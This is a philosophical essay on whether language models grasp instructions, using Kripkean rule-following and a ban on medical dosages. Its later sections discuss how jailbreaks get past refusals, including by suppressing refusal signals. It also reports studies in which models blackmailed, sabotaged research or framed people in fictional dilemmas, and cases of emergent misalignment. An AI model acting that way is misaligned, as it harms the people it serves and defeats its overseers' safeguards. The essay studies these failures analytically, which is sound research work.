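Engineers design a language model's structure and training, but they don't choose its weights one by one. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a similar case, an imaginary program called SmartCredit that rates creditworthiness. It starts as a general-purpose neural network. Its programmers give it millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor, and the network repeatedly adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those scores. With different examples, the same network could have learned to guess people's political affiliations or favourite films.

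Nobody decided what any of SmartCredit's roughly 150,000 connections should do, so we can't identify its malfunctions by consulting a plan. But training supplies a standard, since an output counts as an error if it is far from the assessor's score.

This standard covers only the cases in the training data, and infinitely many functions fit those cases. It can also conflict with what the programmers wanted. If an assessor misread someone's salary and gave her a score of 550 instead of 700, training pushes the network towards 550. That score is right by the training data but wrong if the program is supposed to measure creditworthiness. To call it wrong, we have to appeal to the programmers' intentions again, as Kripke predicted.

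The developers of language models have intentions too, and they often write them down. If a developer forbids giving dosages and the model gives one, the product has failed by the developer's standard. But something can fail by its maker's standard without grasping anything, as a stuck thermostat does. The question is whether the model's own dispositions could amount to grasping the instruction.

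### What a model is disposed to do

A model's dispositions are easier to describe exactly than a person's. For any sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) that fits in its context window, its fixed weights determine a score for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Usually the probability of a token with score sᵢ is

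pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice is.

Suppose someone asks a language model how much ibuprofen to take, and only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. One begins a refusal and has a score of 3, and the other begins a dosage and has a score of 0. The model starts to refuse 95 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 82 percent at 2, and 99.8 percent at 0.5. The simple conditional analysis defines the model's disposition by what it would do if someone asked the question, but there is no single thing it would do, only a probability for each possible reply. Those probabilities also depend on the temperature, which is not part of the weights.

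### The weights, the prompt or the whole product?

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* identifies a model with the function from token sequences to scores. They treat everything else, including the temperature and any standing instructions, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase. They consider this choice largely conventional, and suggest that the model should include whatever stays fixed every time researchers evaluate it.

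The choice affects who or what could grasp the instruction. The weights alone have not received it, so if nobody mentions a restriction, the model may answer the question about ibuprofen. Its weights dispose it to withhold dosages if the text contains an instruction to do so, and to supply them if the text contains a request for a pharmacist's reference table. Similarly, a nurse who knows English is ready to understand an order that nobody has given her yet.

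Developers usually give such instructions in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's first message. The disposition to withhold dosages belongs to the weights together with this prompt, rather than to the weights alone.

A finished product may also include a memory, search tools and filters. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses programs that store observations, plans and goals as sentences and repeatedly feed the important ones back to a language model. One such program had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The paper argues that the program has beliefs and desires on any plausible theory that requires only dispositions to act and think in certain ways. The language model alone would have kept no information about the party once the text about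 it was gone from its input.

Components other than the model can make a product conform to an instruction without contributing to any grasp of it. Suppose the model ignores the system prompt and writes a dosage every time, but a perfect filter deletes it before the user sees it. Harding and Sharadin say that in such cases the model keeps its general ability to produce the forbidden text, while the model and filter together lack it. Handfield and Bird said much the same about the pile of uranium and its fail-safe rods. The product never gives a dosage, although possibly nothing in it responds to the instruction's content.

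Grasping an instruction differs from obeying it, since a nurse can understand an order and ignore it. So a dispositionalist account of grasping "do not give medical dosages" should include dispositions to recognise which replies break the instruction, to explain what it forbids and to apply it to new drugs, rather than equate grasp with withholding dosages. A model could have all these dispositions and still give dosages.

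### Three objections to one instruction

The finitude objection has less force here than for addition. A model cannot reply to a conversation longer than its context window, so it can neither follow nor break the instruction in such a conversation. The word "dosage" still applies to longer texts, but a dosage normally fits into a sentence or two. A model could look for a dosage in any short stretch of an enormous document, much as Tennant's speaker could check any column of an enormous sum. The sceptic can reply, as with sums, that the model's responses to these stretches are mistakes.

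Error is a bigger problem. Suppose a model withholds every dosage in milligrams but tells parents how many teaspoons of cough syrup to give a child. We could say that it has misunderstood the instruction, or that it has correctly followed a narrower one, "do not give dosages in milligrams". If its grasp consists in its actual pattern of replies, the second description is right and the teaspoons are not a mistake, just as the adder who never carries makes no mistake on a dispositional account.

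Random sampling adds a difficulty that Kripke did not consider. If the model withholds a dosage in 95 of 100 attempts, Warren could treat the other five as slips because they differ from its response in the overwhelming majority of cases. But at a high enough temperature the slips would be in the majority, and Warren would need a reason to call a lower temperature normal. For people, he appealed to the conditions in which the mind evolved, and the nearest equivalent for a model is probably the conditions of its training. This is a reasonable extension of his account because those conditions can be described without saying what anything means. It doesn't help with the teaspoons, which the model may give at every temperature.

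The normativity objection is in one respect easier to answer for an instruction than for Kripke's "+". The instruction to leave out dosages is an English sentence with a public meaning, and the developer wants the model to comply. Those two facts are enough to explain why a reply containing a dosage is wrong, whatever the model's dispositions. But they make the standard external to the model. A printer programmed to leave out dosages can also print correctly or incorrectly, but it has no grasp of why. A dispositionalist has to explain what the model has that the printer lacks.

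### Would it succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin offer a way to separate a model's competence from what it happens to do. Their proposal adapts an old analysis of human abilities, on which someone can do a thing if she would do it if she tried. Slightly simplified, it is as follows:

A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

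Saying that a model is "trying" to do X means here that its output is best explained as directed at X, and does not imply that the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for this by checking whether the output changes when we change something that matters to X and stays the same when we change something that doesn't.

Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", and the model answers 57. This is the correct sum, but the model will still answer 57 if we replace 23 with 24, so it was not adding. If the instruction had instead been to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model might again have answered 57. Replacing "+" with "plus" would then probably change the answer, although it should make no difference to someone who is adding.

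We can test the dosage instruction in the same way. A model that is trying to follow it should withhold the ibuprofen dose however the user phrases the question, but still explain how ibuprofen works if asked. A model that refuses every medical question would pass the first part of this test but fail the second.

The analysis also explains why a refusal is not a failed attempt. Harding and Sharadin think that training on human ratings mostly changes how often a model tries to produce harmful text and leaves its ability to do so intact. So a model may be able to state the usual dose of ibuprofen even if it never does.

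This analysis can supply the optimal conditions that dispositionalists have looked for only if they assume what they are trying to explain. They would ignore the cases in which the model isn't trying and let its other responses fix what it means. The test does not mention meaning or belief, but someone has to decide which changes matter. Evaluators can decide because they start by choosing an ability, such as adding, and ask whether the model has it. Dispositionalists cannot start that way, because whether switching from milligrams to teaspoons matters depends on which instruction the model is trying to follow, which their account is supposed to determine.

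The adder who never carries answers 28 to 19 + 19 and 38 to 29 + 19, and would give the same answers if we said "plus". She therefore passes the test for trying to add, and also the test for trying to compute ⊞. Her answers are wrong if she is trying to add, but if she is trying to compute ⊞ they are right, and Harding and Sharadin's procedure does not count them as evidence about whether she can add. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural tests will sometimes leave the best explanation open, and suggest looking at a model's internal computations as well.

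A model also has too many abilities for them to determine meaning. A capable model can add, and it can quadd if someone gives it the definition. It can both withhold dosages and supply them. Harding and Sharadin require only that the model succeed under some set of conditions, which is sensible for abilities, since a person can swim even if she spends most of her life on land. But if a model can follow either of two rival rules, we cannot tell from that which one it associates with a given sentence.

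### A test of beliefs and instructed decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a model's responses to many questions fit together as they would if it had beliefs. They studied nine models in three settings: deciding whether patients should have a test for chronic kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In each setting, they asked each model 16 separate questions about each of 500 cases. Three were about how likely something was, and 13 called for a yes-or-no decision.

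They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. This number represents how strongly the model believes, for example, that the patient has kidney disease. For each decision, they assumed that

log odds of "yes" = a + b × (log odds of z), with b greater than 0

The log odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula requires the model to become more likely to say yes as its degree of belief rises. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict the other.

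This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, asking for a single probability achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

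In one part of the study, the researchers instructed models to say yes only if the probability of disease was above a threshold, such as 20 percent. They also expressed that threshold as a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, which breaks even at 20 percent. A third version told models that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Among the three models whose thresholds they plotted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to using the given threshold in all three versions. Google's small Gemma 3 4B was further off, and weaker models often required a higher probability before betting.

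These results are good evidence that capable models do more than react to the wording of an instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra made nearly the same decisions when given each of three very different sentences. Smolin and Wilder's predictions for the best models also remained accurate for a kind of instruction, or a whole setting, that they had not used to fit the formula. A dispositionalist can reasonably count such patterns towards a grasp of what an instruction requires.

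The results do not answer Kripke's sceptic, and Smolin and Wilder do not claim that they do. They describe z as a degree of belief about kidney disease because they know what their questions mean. They also point out that one number could have encoded arbitrary behaviour if they had allowed any relationship between z and the answers, so they had to restrict themselves to simple relationships that make sense for a believer. Similarly, the sceptic argues that a sufficiently strange rule will fit any set of answers. Smolin and Wilder checked whether two numbers per case, or a more flexible formula, would predict better, and found no detectable improvement. This supports the simple description as a way of predicting models' answers, but a sceptic could still ask why the simplest description should fix what a model means.

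The study also bears on what has the dispositions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Still, evidence from one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict the answers that followed another. So some of what we might call a model's beliefs belong to its weights, and some only to the weights together with a particular text.

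### Do a model's words mean anything?

Everything so far treats a model's output as language. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that it only looks like language. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks an animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see it is a cricket bat. What she said seems false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention helps determine what she said. They extend this point to every expression, since any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages.

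The instruction about dosages is ambiguous too, because "give" could mean "state" or "administer". The difference could matter for a robot on a hospital ward. The developer's intention determines what the sentence means, but the model may still interpret it differently.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and what someone says, which Sita can have without thinking about it. She has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and the concept that leads her to say "bat" determines which she means. They object that a language model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to the animal or the cricket bat. They add that the model learns only which tokens tend to follow which, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

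The point about vectors holds only for the first step of the process. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a modern model repeatedly replaces each word's vector with one that reflects the surrounding text. The vectors for "bat" soon differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, which can affect what the model writes next. This removes one reason for thinking models could not have the kind of connection Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, though it does not show that either vector represents an animal.

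Grindrod also rejects the first premise. He doubts that models have mental states with content, but argues that their words can still be meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen hold a similar view. They argue that someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use "Peano" to refer to him, because she picked up the name from people who did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that she must at least intend to use the name as those people did, citing Kripke's example of a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

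Grindrod may well be right that a language model's words have meaning, but this would not be enough for the model to grasp an instruction. The leaflet in a box of ibuprofen contains meaningful sentences about dosages without understanding them.

### Could training give a model's states a meaning?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors in a model trained only on text could be about anything outside the text. Drawing on theories of representation in philosophy and cognitive science, they set two conditions for an internal state, rather than a word, to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes misrepresentation possible. For example, some neurons in the visual system have the function of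 detecting edges, so they misrepresent when they fire with no edge present.

They argue that models can meet both conditions. People write in response to the world, so their text carries information about it, and developers train models further to make their answers more accurate. In a later restatement, they say that internal states survive this training because those states carry information that helps the model give true answers. They add, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that only predicts legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position of the pieces.

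On this view, training a model to withhold dosages could give it a state whose function is to detect them. If the state missed one, it would misrepresent the reply, so the model could make real mistakes. This resembles Millikan's account of the hoverfly and has a similar difficulty. Suppose the people who rated the model's answers during training never noticed dosages in teaspoons. Training would have favored states that detected dosages in milligrams. It is unclear whether giving a dosage in teaspoons would be a mistake or fall outside the state's function. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, even though people wrote the training text.

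Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the important question is how a model's states connect to things in the world, but says it is still unanswered. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim less than a dispositionalist about instructions needs, because they say a system can have states with content without understanding language or having a mind.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks looking inside the model is a mistake. Following Wittgenstein, Fenoglio distinguishes producing outputs that fit a pattern from following a rule. Following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge what one does, ask for reasons and hold one responsible. People check a model's outputs and decide whether to rely on them, but the model has no commitments of its own and is accountable to nobody. Fenoglio says no behavioural evidence could show otherwise,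 because whether the model follows a rule depends on its position in the practice, not on what it can do.

Fenoglio's theory explains why a developer, rather than a model, is responsible for a harmful dosage, but it is less convincing as an account of grasping an instruction. A small child can understand "don't touch the stove" before anyone would hold her responsible for touching it. Fenoglio could reply that the child's parents already treat her as someone who will become responsible. But then two creatures with exactly the same dispositions could differ in whether they understand a sentence, just because other people expect different things of them. A dispositionalist will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

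### When a model corrects itself

Ginsborg's account requires less than Fenoglio's. A speaker must have the right dispositions and take her response to be appropriate, but nobody has to hold her responsible. Some models seem to show something like this attitude. In its written reasoning, a model might draft "400 mg every six hours", note that this would be a dosage, and refer the user to a pharmacist instead.

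Fenoglio discusses research in which models predict their own behaviour, recognise text they have written and sometimes report on their internal states. In one experiment, a researcher inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether this affected what the model reported about itself. The model's reports sometimes reflected the inserted concept, but very unreliably. Fenoglio argues that even reliable reports would show only that one state of the model causes another, not that the model accepts a standard.

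Ginsborg would probably agree that the model's words are not enough to show that it takes its answer to be wrong, since she said the same of an assistant who is merely disposed to say "Sorry, I meant block" after a closer look. Models have also learned from text in which people often correct themselves, so a model could write "that was wrong" without taking anything to be wrong.

This is a good reason to give little weight to the apology, but a weaker reason to dismiss the change in the model's later behaviour. If the model removes the dosage, rewrites the advice that depended on it and avoids similar dosages in later answers, it is treating the draft as a mistake, much as a person would. We credit Ginsborg's child with finding 42 appropriate partly because the adult's question surprises her and she insists on her answer. Ginsborg does not reduce the child's attitude to this behaviour, so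 she can deny that a model with similar behaviour has the same attitude. She would then need to say what else the child has, but her account takes the attitude as basic.

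## When a jailbreak works, was the rule blocked or was it never the model's rule?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained or instructed it not to do. Suppose a model withholds medical dosages from everyone who asks in an ordinary way, but an unusual message gets it to state one. We could describe this in two ways:

- On the masking reading, the model has the rule "do not give medical dosages", and the message stopped it from acting on that rule.
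- On the narrower-rule reading, the model never had that rule. It had another, which calls for the same replies to ordinary messages but not to this one.

The narrower rule has the same form as quaddition:

withhold the dosage, if the request is similar enough to those in the model's training

give the dosage, otherwise

A speaker who answers 125 to 68 + 57 has done nothing to suggest that she means quaddition. But a jailbroken model has given a reply that breaks the written rule and fits the narrower one, so it is more like the adder who never carries. Her answers fit ⊞, so we need something besides her answers to show that she means addition.

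Both readings are too easy to apply after the fact, because we can attribute any failure to masking and can always add another exception to a narrower rule. A defender of masking should therefore be able to identify something in the model that still works as the written rule requires. A defender of the narrower rule should be able to predict which other messages will get the model to give dosages.

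### Is the obstacle inside the model?

Handfield and Bird argued that an obstacle inside a thing removes a disposition, while one outside it may only mask the disposition. A jailbreak comes from outside and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In a new conversation the model will withhold dosages again, just as a wrapped glass will break if someone unwraps and strikes it. But the model's susceptibility to the jailbreak is intrinsic, since every exact copy of the model shares it, and it lasts until someone retrains the model.

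An obstacle isn't intrinsic just because the susceptibility to it is. Packing would protect any fragile glass, and this is a lasting fact about the glass, but that fact doesn't make the glass less fragile. Handfield and Bird also count a loud noise as a mask, although the noise makes someone forget to carry when adding only because of how his mind works.

A more important difference is that packing is separate from the blow, whereas a jailbreak is part of the request. The rule "Do not give medical dosages" covers requests in any wording. If a glass broke under metal hammers but never under wooden ones, we would say that it was not disposed to break when struck with wood, rather than that the wood masked its fragility. This supports the narrower-rule reading when a message only rewords a request, but less strongly when the message contains something that would also mislead a careful person.

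The different views of intrinsic masks lead to different conclusions:

- On Handfield and Bird's view, if the fault lies in the model, then the model as a whole is not disposed to withhold dosages whatever the wording. It has only a narrower disposition.
- Fara allows temporary obstacles to mask a disposition but not permanent ones. The message lasts for one conversation and the susceptibility lasts as long as the weights, so the answer depends on which of them we call the obstacle.
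- On Kittle's test, a model that withholds dosages in 95 percent of the relevant cases can have a strong disposition to withhold them and a weak one to give them. But the figure may be 95 percent for ordinary users and far lower for people trying to break the rule, and the test doesn't tell us whose messages are relevant.
- Clarke and Lewis allow a thing to keep a disposition despite a lasting intrinsic obstacle. The model can then have both dispositions, which brings back the privileging problem.

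Retraining can remove a safeguard altogether, and starting a new conversation then does not bring the refusals back. This resembles a fink, which removes a disposition instead of blocking it. The comparison isn't exact, because a fink acts when the stimulus arrives and people usually retrain a model beforehand. Someone who retrained the model each time a forbidden request came in, before it could reply, would be a true fink.

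### Millière on shallow dispositions

Raphaël Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that the usual methods of alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended, produce only shallow dispositions. Developers typically ask people to compare sample answers, then adjust the model towards the answers they prefer. The aim is to make it helpful, honest and harmless. In outline, the argument is:

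1. A single request can set helpfulness against harmlessness.
2. Training gives a model dispositions to respond to certain kinds of prompt, but no way of reasoning about which norm matters more.
3. So when a prompt triggers both dispositions, the model's reply depends on which one the wording triggers more strongly.
4. So someone who chooses the wording carefully can get the harmful reply.

People face such conflicts too, but they can stop and weigh them. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone who has made a promise can see that preventing a serious accident matters more than keeping the promise.

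Millière uses "shallow" in two senses. First, like Harding and Sharadin, Millière thinks training leaves the model able to produce harmful text and only makes that text harder to obtain. Millière cites evidence that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and that further training on a few malicious examples can undo its effects. Second, the resulting refusals extend only to prompts similar to those in training.

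Only the second sense supports the narrower-rule reading, because a model can have a rule and still be able to break it. The third step of the argument even suggests masking, since it describes a disposition to refuse that is present but outweighed by a stronger one.

One objection is that people also fall for confidence tricks. Millière replies that they do so mainly when they fail to deliberate, for example under time pressure, and that training makes them much harder to fool. This reasonably defends the value of deliberation, but the comparison also helps the masking reading. If a fraudster talks an employee into revealing a password, we say that she broke her rule, not that her rule was always "keep passwords secret except from convincing fraudsters". We say this partly because she would be horrified to learn what she had done. A dispositionalist can count that reaction among her dispositions,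 so Millière's contrast is between dispositions to answer and dispositions to reconsider.

Models that reason in writing before they answer might have dispositions of the second kind. Millière found that one of the first, DeepSeek's R1, sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied anyway. OpenAI's o1 resisted the most effective jailbreaks on one benchmark better than the company's earlier GPT-4o, but still failed against 28 percent of attacks. Much more capable models have since replaced R1 and o1. Millière thinks training models to reason about safety policies before they answer is promising, and OpenAI had begun to do this with o1.

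### Are jailbreaks evidence of misaligned goals?

An online forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, draws a stronger conclusion. Inner misalignment means that a model trained towards one objective has learned to pursue another. The post considers only requests that are plainly and seriously harmful, and argues roughly as follows:

1. The model knows that fulfilling these requests is wrong.
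2. Nobody rewarded it for fulfilling them in training.
3. Some unusual inputs still get it to fulfil them.
4. So it never adopted the rule against helping people do serious harm. It learned narrower substitutes that produce the same refusals in training.

The post argues against the view that alignment will be easy because simple human values are common in the text that models learn from. It argues that if the view were right, this rule should have been one of the easiest to teach.

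The argument moves too quickly from the third step to the fourth, and the best replies in the comments offer other explanations. One commenter points out that some jailbreaks con a model by giving it false reasons that would make its answer morally acceptable if they were true. Such a trick works only because the model responds to moral reasons. This reply is good where it applies, but another commenter objects that most jailbreaks don't work by making a model believe something false, and the two disagree about how common each kind is.

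A second reply is that a language model can write as many different characters. Some jailbreaks get another character to answer, while the helpful assistant keeps its values. On this view, the jailbreak neither masks the assistant's rule nor reveals a narrower one, because a different character is responding. The post answers that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. The reply also risks being circular. If we say that a different character must have answered whenever the model breaks the rule, the assistant can never break it. We need a way to tell which character is answering without first checking whether it obeyed.

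Someone else comments that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect. This seems right, since having a rule may be a matter of degree, as Båve said of having a concept. But it doesn't explain what the imperfection is.

### Does the model still register the harm?

If a jailbreak masks a model's rule, the model may still recognise that the request is harmful while complying with it. Researchers can look for this in its internal activity, which they record as a long list of numbers. They use many example requests to calculate

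harmfulness direction = average activity for harmful requests − average activity for harmless requests

The further the activity for a new request lies in this direction, the more the model seems to treat that request as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that this direction differs from another one that controls refusal. They examined the model's activity at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, requests grouped together by whether they were harmful, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model was going to refuse.

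Pushing a model's activity along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse a harmless request. To distinguish the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed its answer about a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request and not just whether it refuses.

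The refusal signal was generally low for jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector. It was 75 percent accurate on one class of jailbreaks against the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model designed to detect unsafe text. The harmfulness signal also remained after they retrained a model to accept harmful requests, so retraining can remove the disposition to refuse without removing the recognition of harm.

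Other results are less favourable to masking. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal itself in most of the models tested, far more in Vicuna 13B than in MPT 7B. But the kinds of jailbreak that lowered it most were not the most successful, so a weaker signal cannot be the whole explanation. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models use the same refusal direction in different languages, but in many languages do not clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones where refusal arises. That fits the narrower-rule reading, since the model's refusals depend on a distinction it draws well only in some languages.

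Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, under three kinds of attack. The first left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal. The second did the reverse, and the model still complied. The third suppressed both. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, however, the harmfulness signal was strong for the first two kinds of attack and moderate for the third. So the model registered harmfulness while writing the reply, even in cases where it had not registered it from the request.

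Chua and colleagues then trained models so that both signals would be active for harmful requests and replies, and neither for harmless ones. This made attacks about 4.7 times less successful on average, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than before. Millière had objected that such methods make models refuse too many harmless requests, but this result suggests that they don't have to. We can't tell from this which signal was at fault, because the training strengthened both.

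When the harmfulness signal stays high, the model has evidently not confused the request with a harmless one. But a model can recognise harm without having a rule against helping with it, just as a thief can know that stealing is wrong. The signal shows that the model can distinguish the cases the written rule covers. A defender of the narrower-rule reading can accept this and still hold that the model's rule was to refuse only some of the requests it recognises as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, so what they call the model's belief about harm may be several narrower classifications rather than one general idea.

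After complying, a model might also say that its answer broke the rule. This would be good evidence that it understands the rule, which is the forum post's assumption about jailbroken models. But asking the model whether its answer broke the rule gives it a new input that draws attention to the rule. Similarly, the adder who never carries might carry when a teacher stands over her. The model's judgement would be better evidence of masking if it also led the model to withdraw the dosage and refuse similar requests later in the conversation.

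### Does alignment training carry over to new cases?

If training teaches a model only a narrower rule, the model should behave well only in cases similar to those it was trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas instead of jailbreaks. The model had a strong goal and could pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time.

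The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and did not give in. The rate fell only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and it fell to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this data.

They then tried examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. These were much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader audit. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

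In another experiment, the researchers trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The contrast between these methods is the best evidence here for separating the two readings. Training on cases like the test seems to have taught the model something close to a narrower rule, because its behaviour improved on those cases but not elsewhere. Training on advice or on the constitution changed its behaviour in situations unlike the training examples, as we would expect if it had learned something more general. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they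 do not fully understand why some methods worked better.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that training examples alone don't determine what a model learns. They gave two models identical alignment training but first trained each on documents about a different specification of how it should behave. The models adopted different values. The same finite set of examples was compatible with both sets of values, as Kripke's sceptic would expect, and the earlier documents influenced which set each model learned.

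Researchers disagree about how well alignment training usually generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's team that it often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods for ten failures, including compliance with jailbreaks, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These findings are compatible, since some methods may teach a broader rule than others.

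### Misalignment that a little training reverses

Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance and then suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

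Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in misaligned models. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active for quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "misaligned persona". Adding it to a normal model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity reduced them. In the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, the pattern was most active during jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play an abnormal character. This gives some support to the view that another character answers in those cases. It also offers a way to identify that character without first checking whether the model obeyed the rule.

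The researchers also took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After only 120 examples, its misalignment score was back to zero. The original misalignment had also come from narrow training, so the speed of the change shows that both ways of behaving were easy to reach from the same weights, but not which of them was the model's rule. If the quick recovery showed that the model had kept its good disposition all along, much as someone who quickly relearns a language must have kept some of it, then the quick corruption would seem to show that it had always had the bad one too.

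The recovery is not always complete either. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on wrong answers to trivia questions, and then on right ones. They scored the worst of ten answers to each test question for harmfulness, from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on wrong answers, and fell only to 0.43 after training on right ones. The largest model recovered much better than the others, falling from 0.80 to 0.18.

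Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. Across 15 models, these self-ratings correlated at 0.79 with measured harmfulness, so they are evidence of how harmful a model is. But after retraining, the trivia models' self-ratings fell to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness was 0.43. Part of the harmful disposition remained but did not show in the self-ratings, which is another reason to test a model's behaviour as well as asking it to rate itself.

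### One answer for every failure?

The evidence suggests that we have to settle the question case by case, because Chua and colleagues found three patterns in a single model and it would be strange to describe them all the same way. Masking fits best when a model registers the harm in a request, would refuse the same request in plain words, and retracts its answer when it reconsiders. The narrower-rule reading fits best when nothing in the model distinguishes the harmful request from a harmless one and the model also fails on other requests of the same kind. When a different character seems to be answering, we first have to decide whether the rule is supposed to belong to that character, to the assistant or to the weights.

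Many failures don't fit any of these descriptions neatly. Chua and colleagues found that a model can fail to detect the harm in a request, then detect it a few words into its reply. We could say that its rule was blocked until it was too late, or that its rule applies to requests but not to the reply it is already writing. To choose, we would have to decide whether the late signal or the completed reply is better evidence of the rule, which is the privileging problem again.

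Developers don't need to solve that problem to benefit from finding out whether a model registers the harm in a request. If it does, training it to act on what it registers may help more than adding examples of harmful requests. If it doesn't, it first has to learn to recognise the cases it misses.
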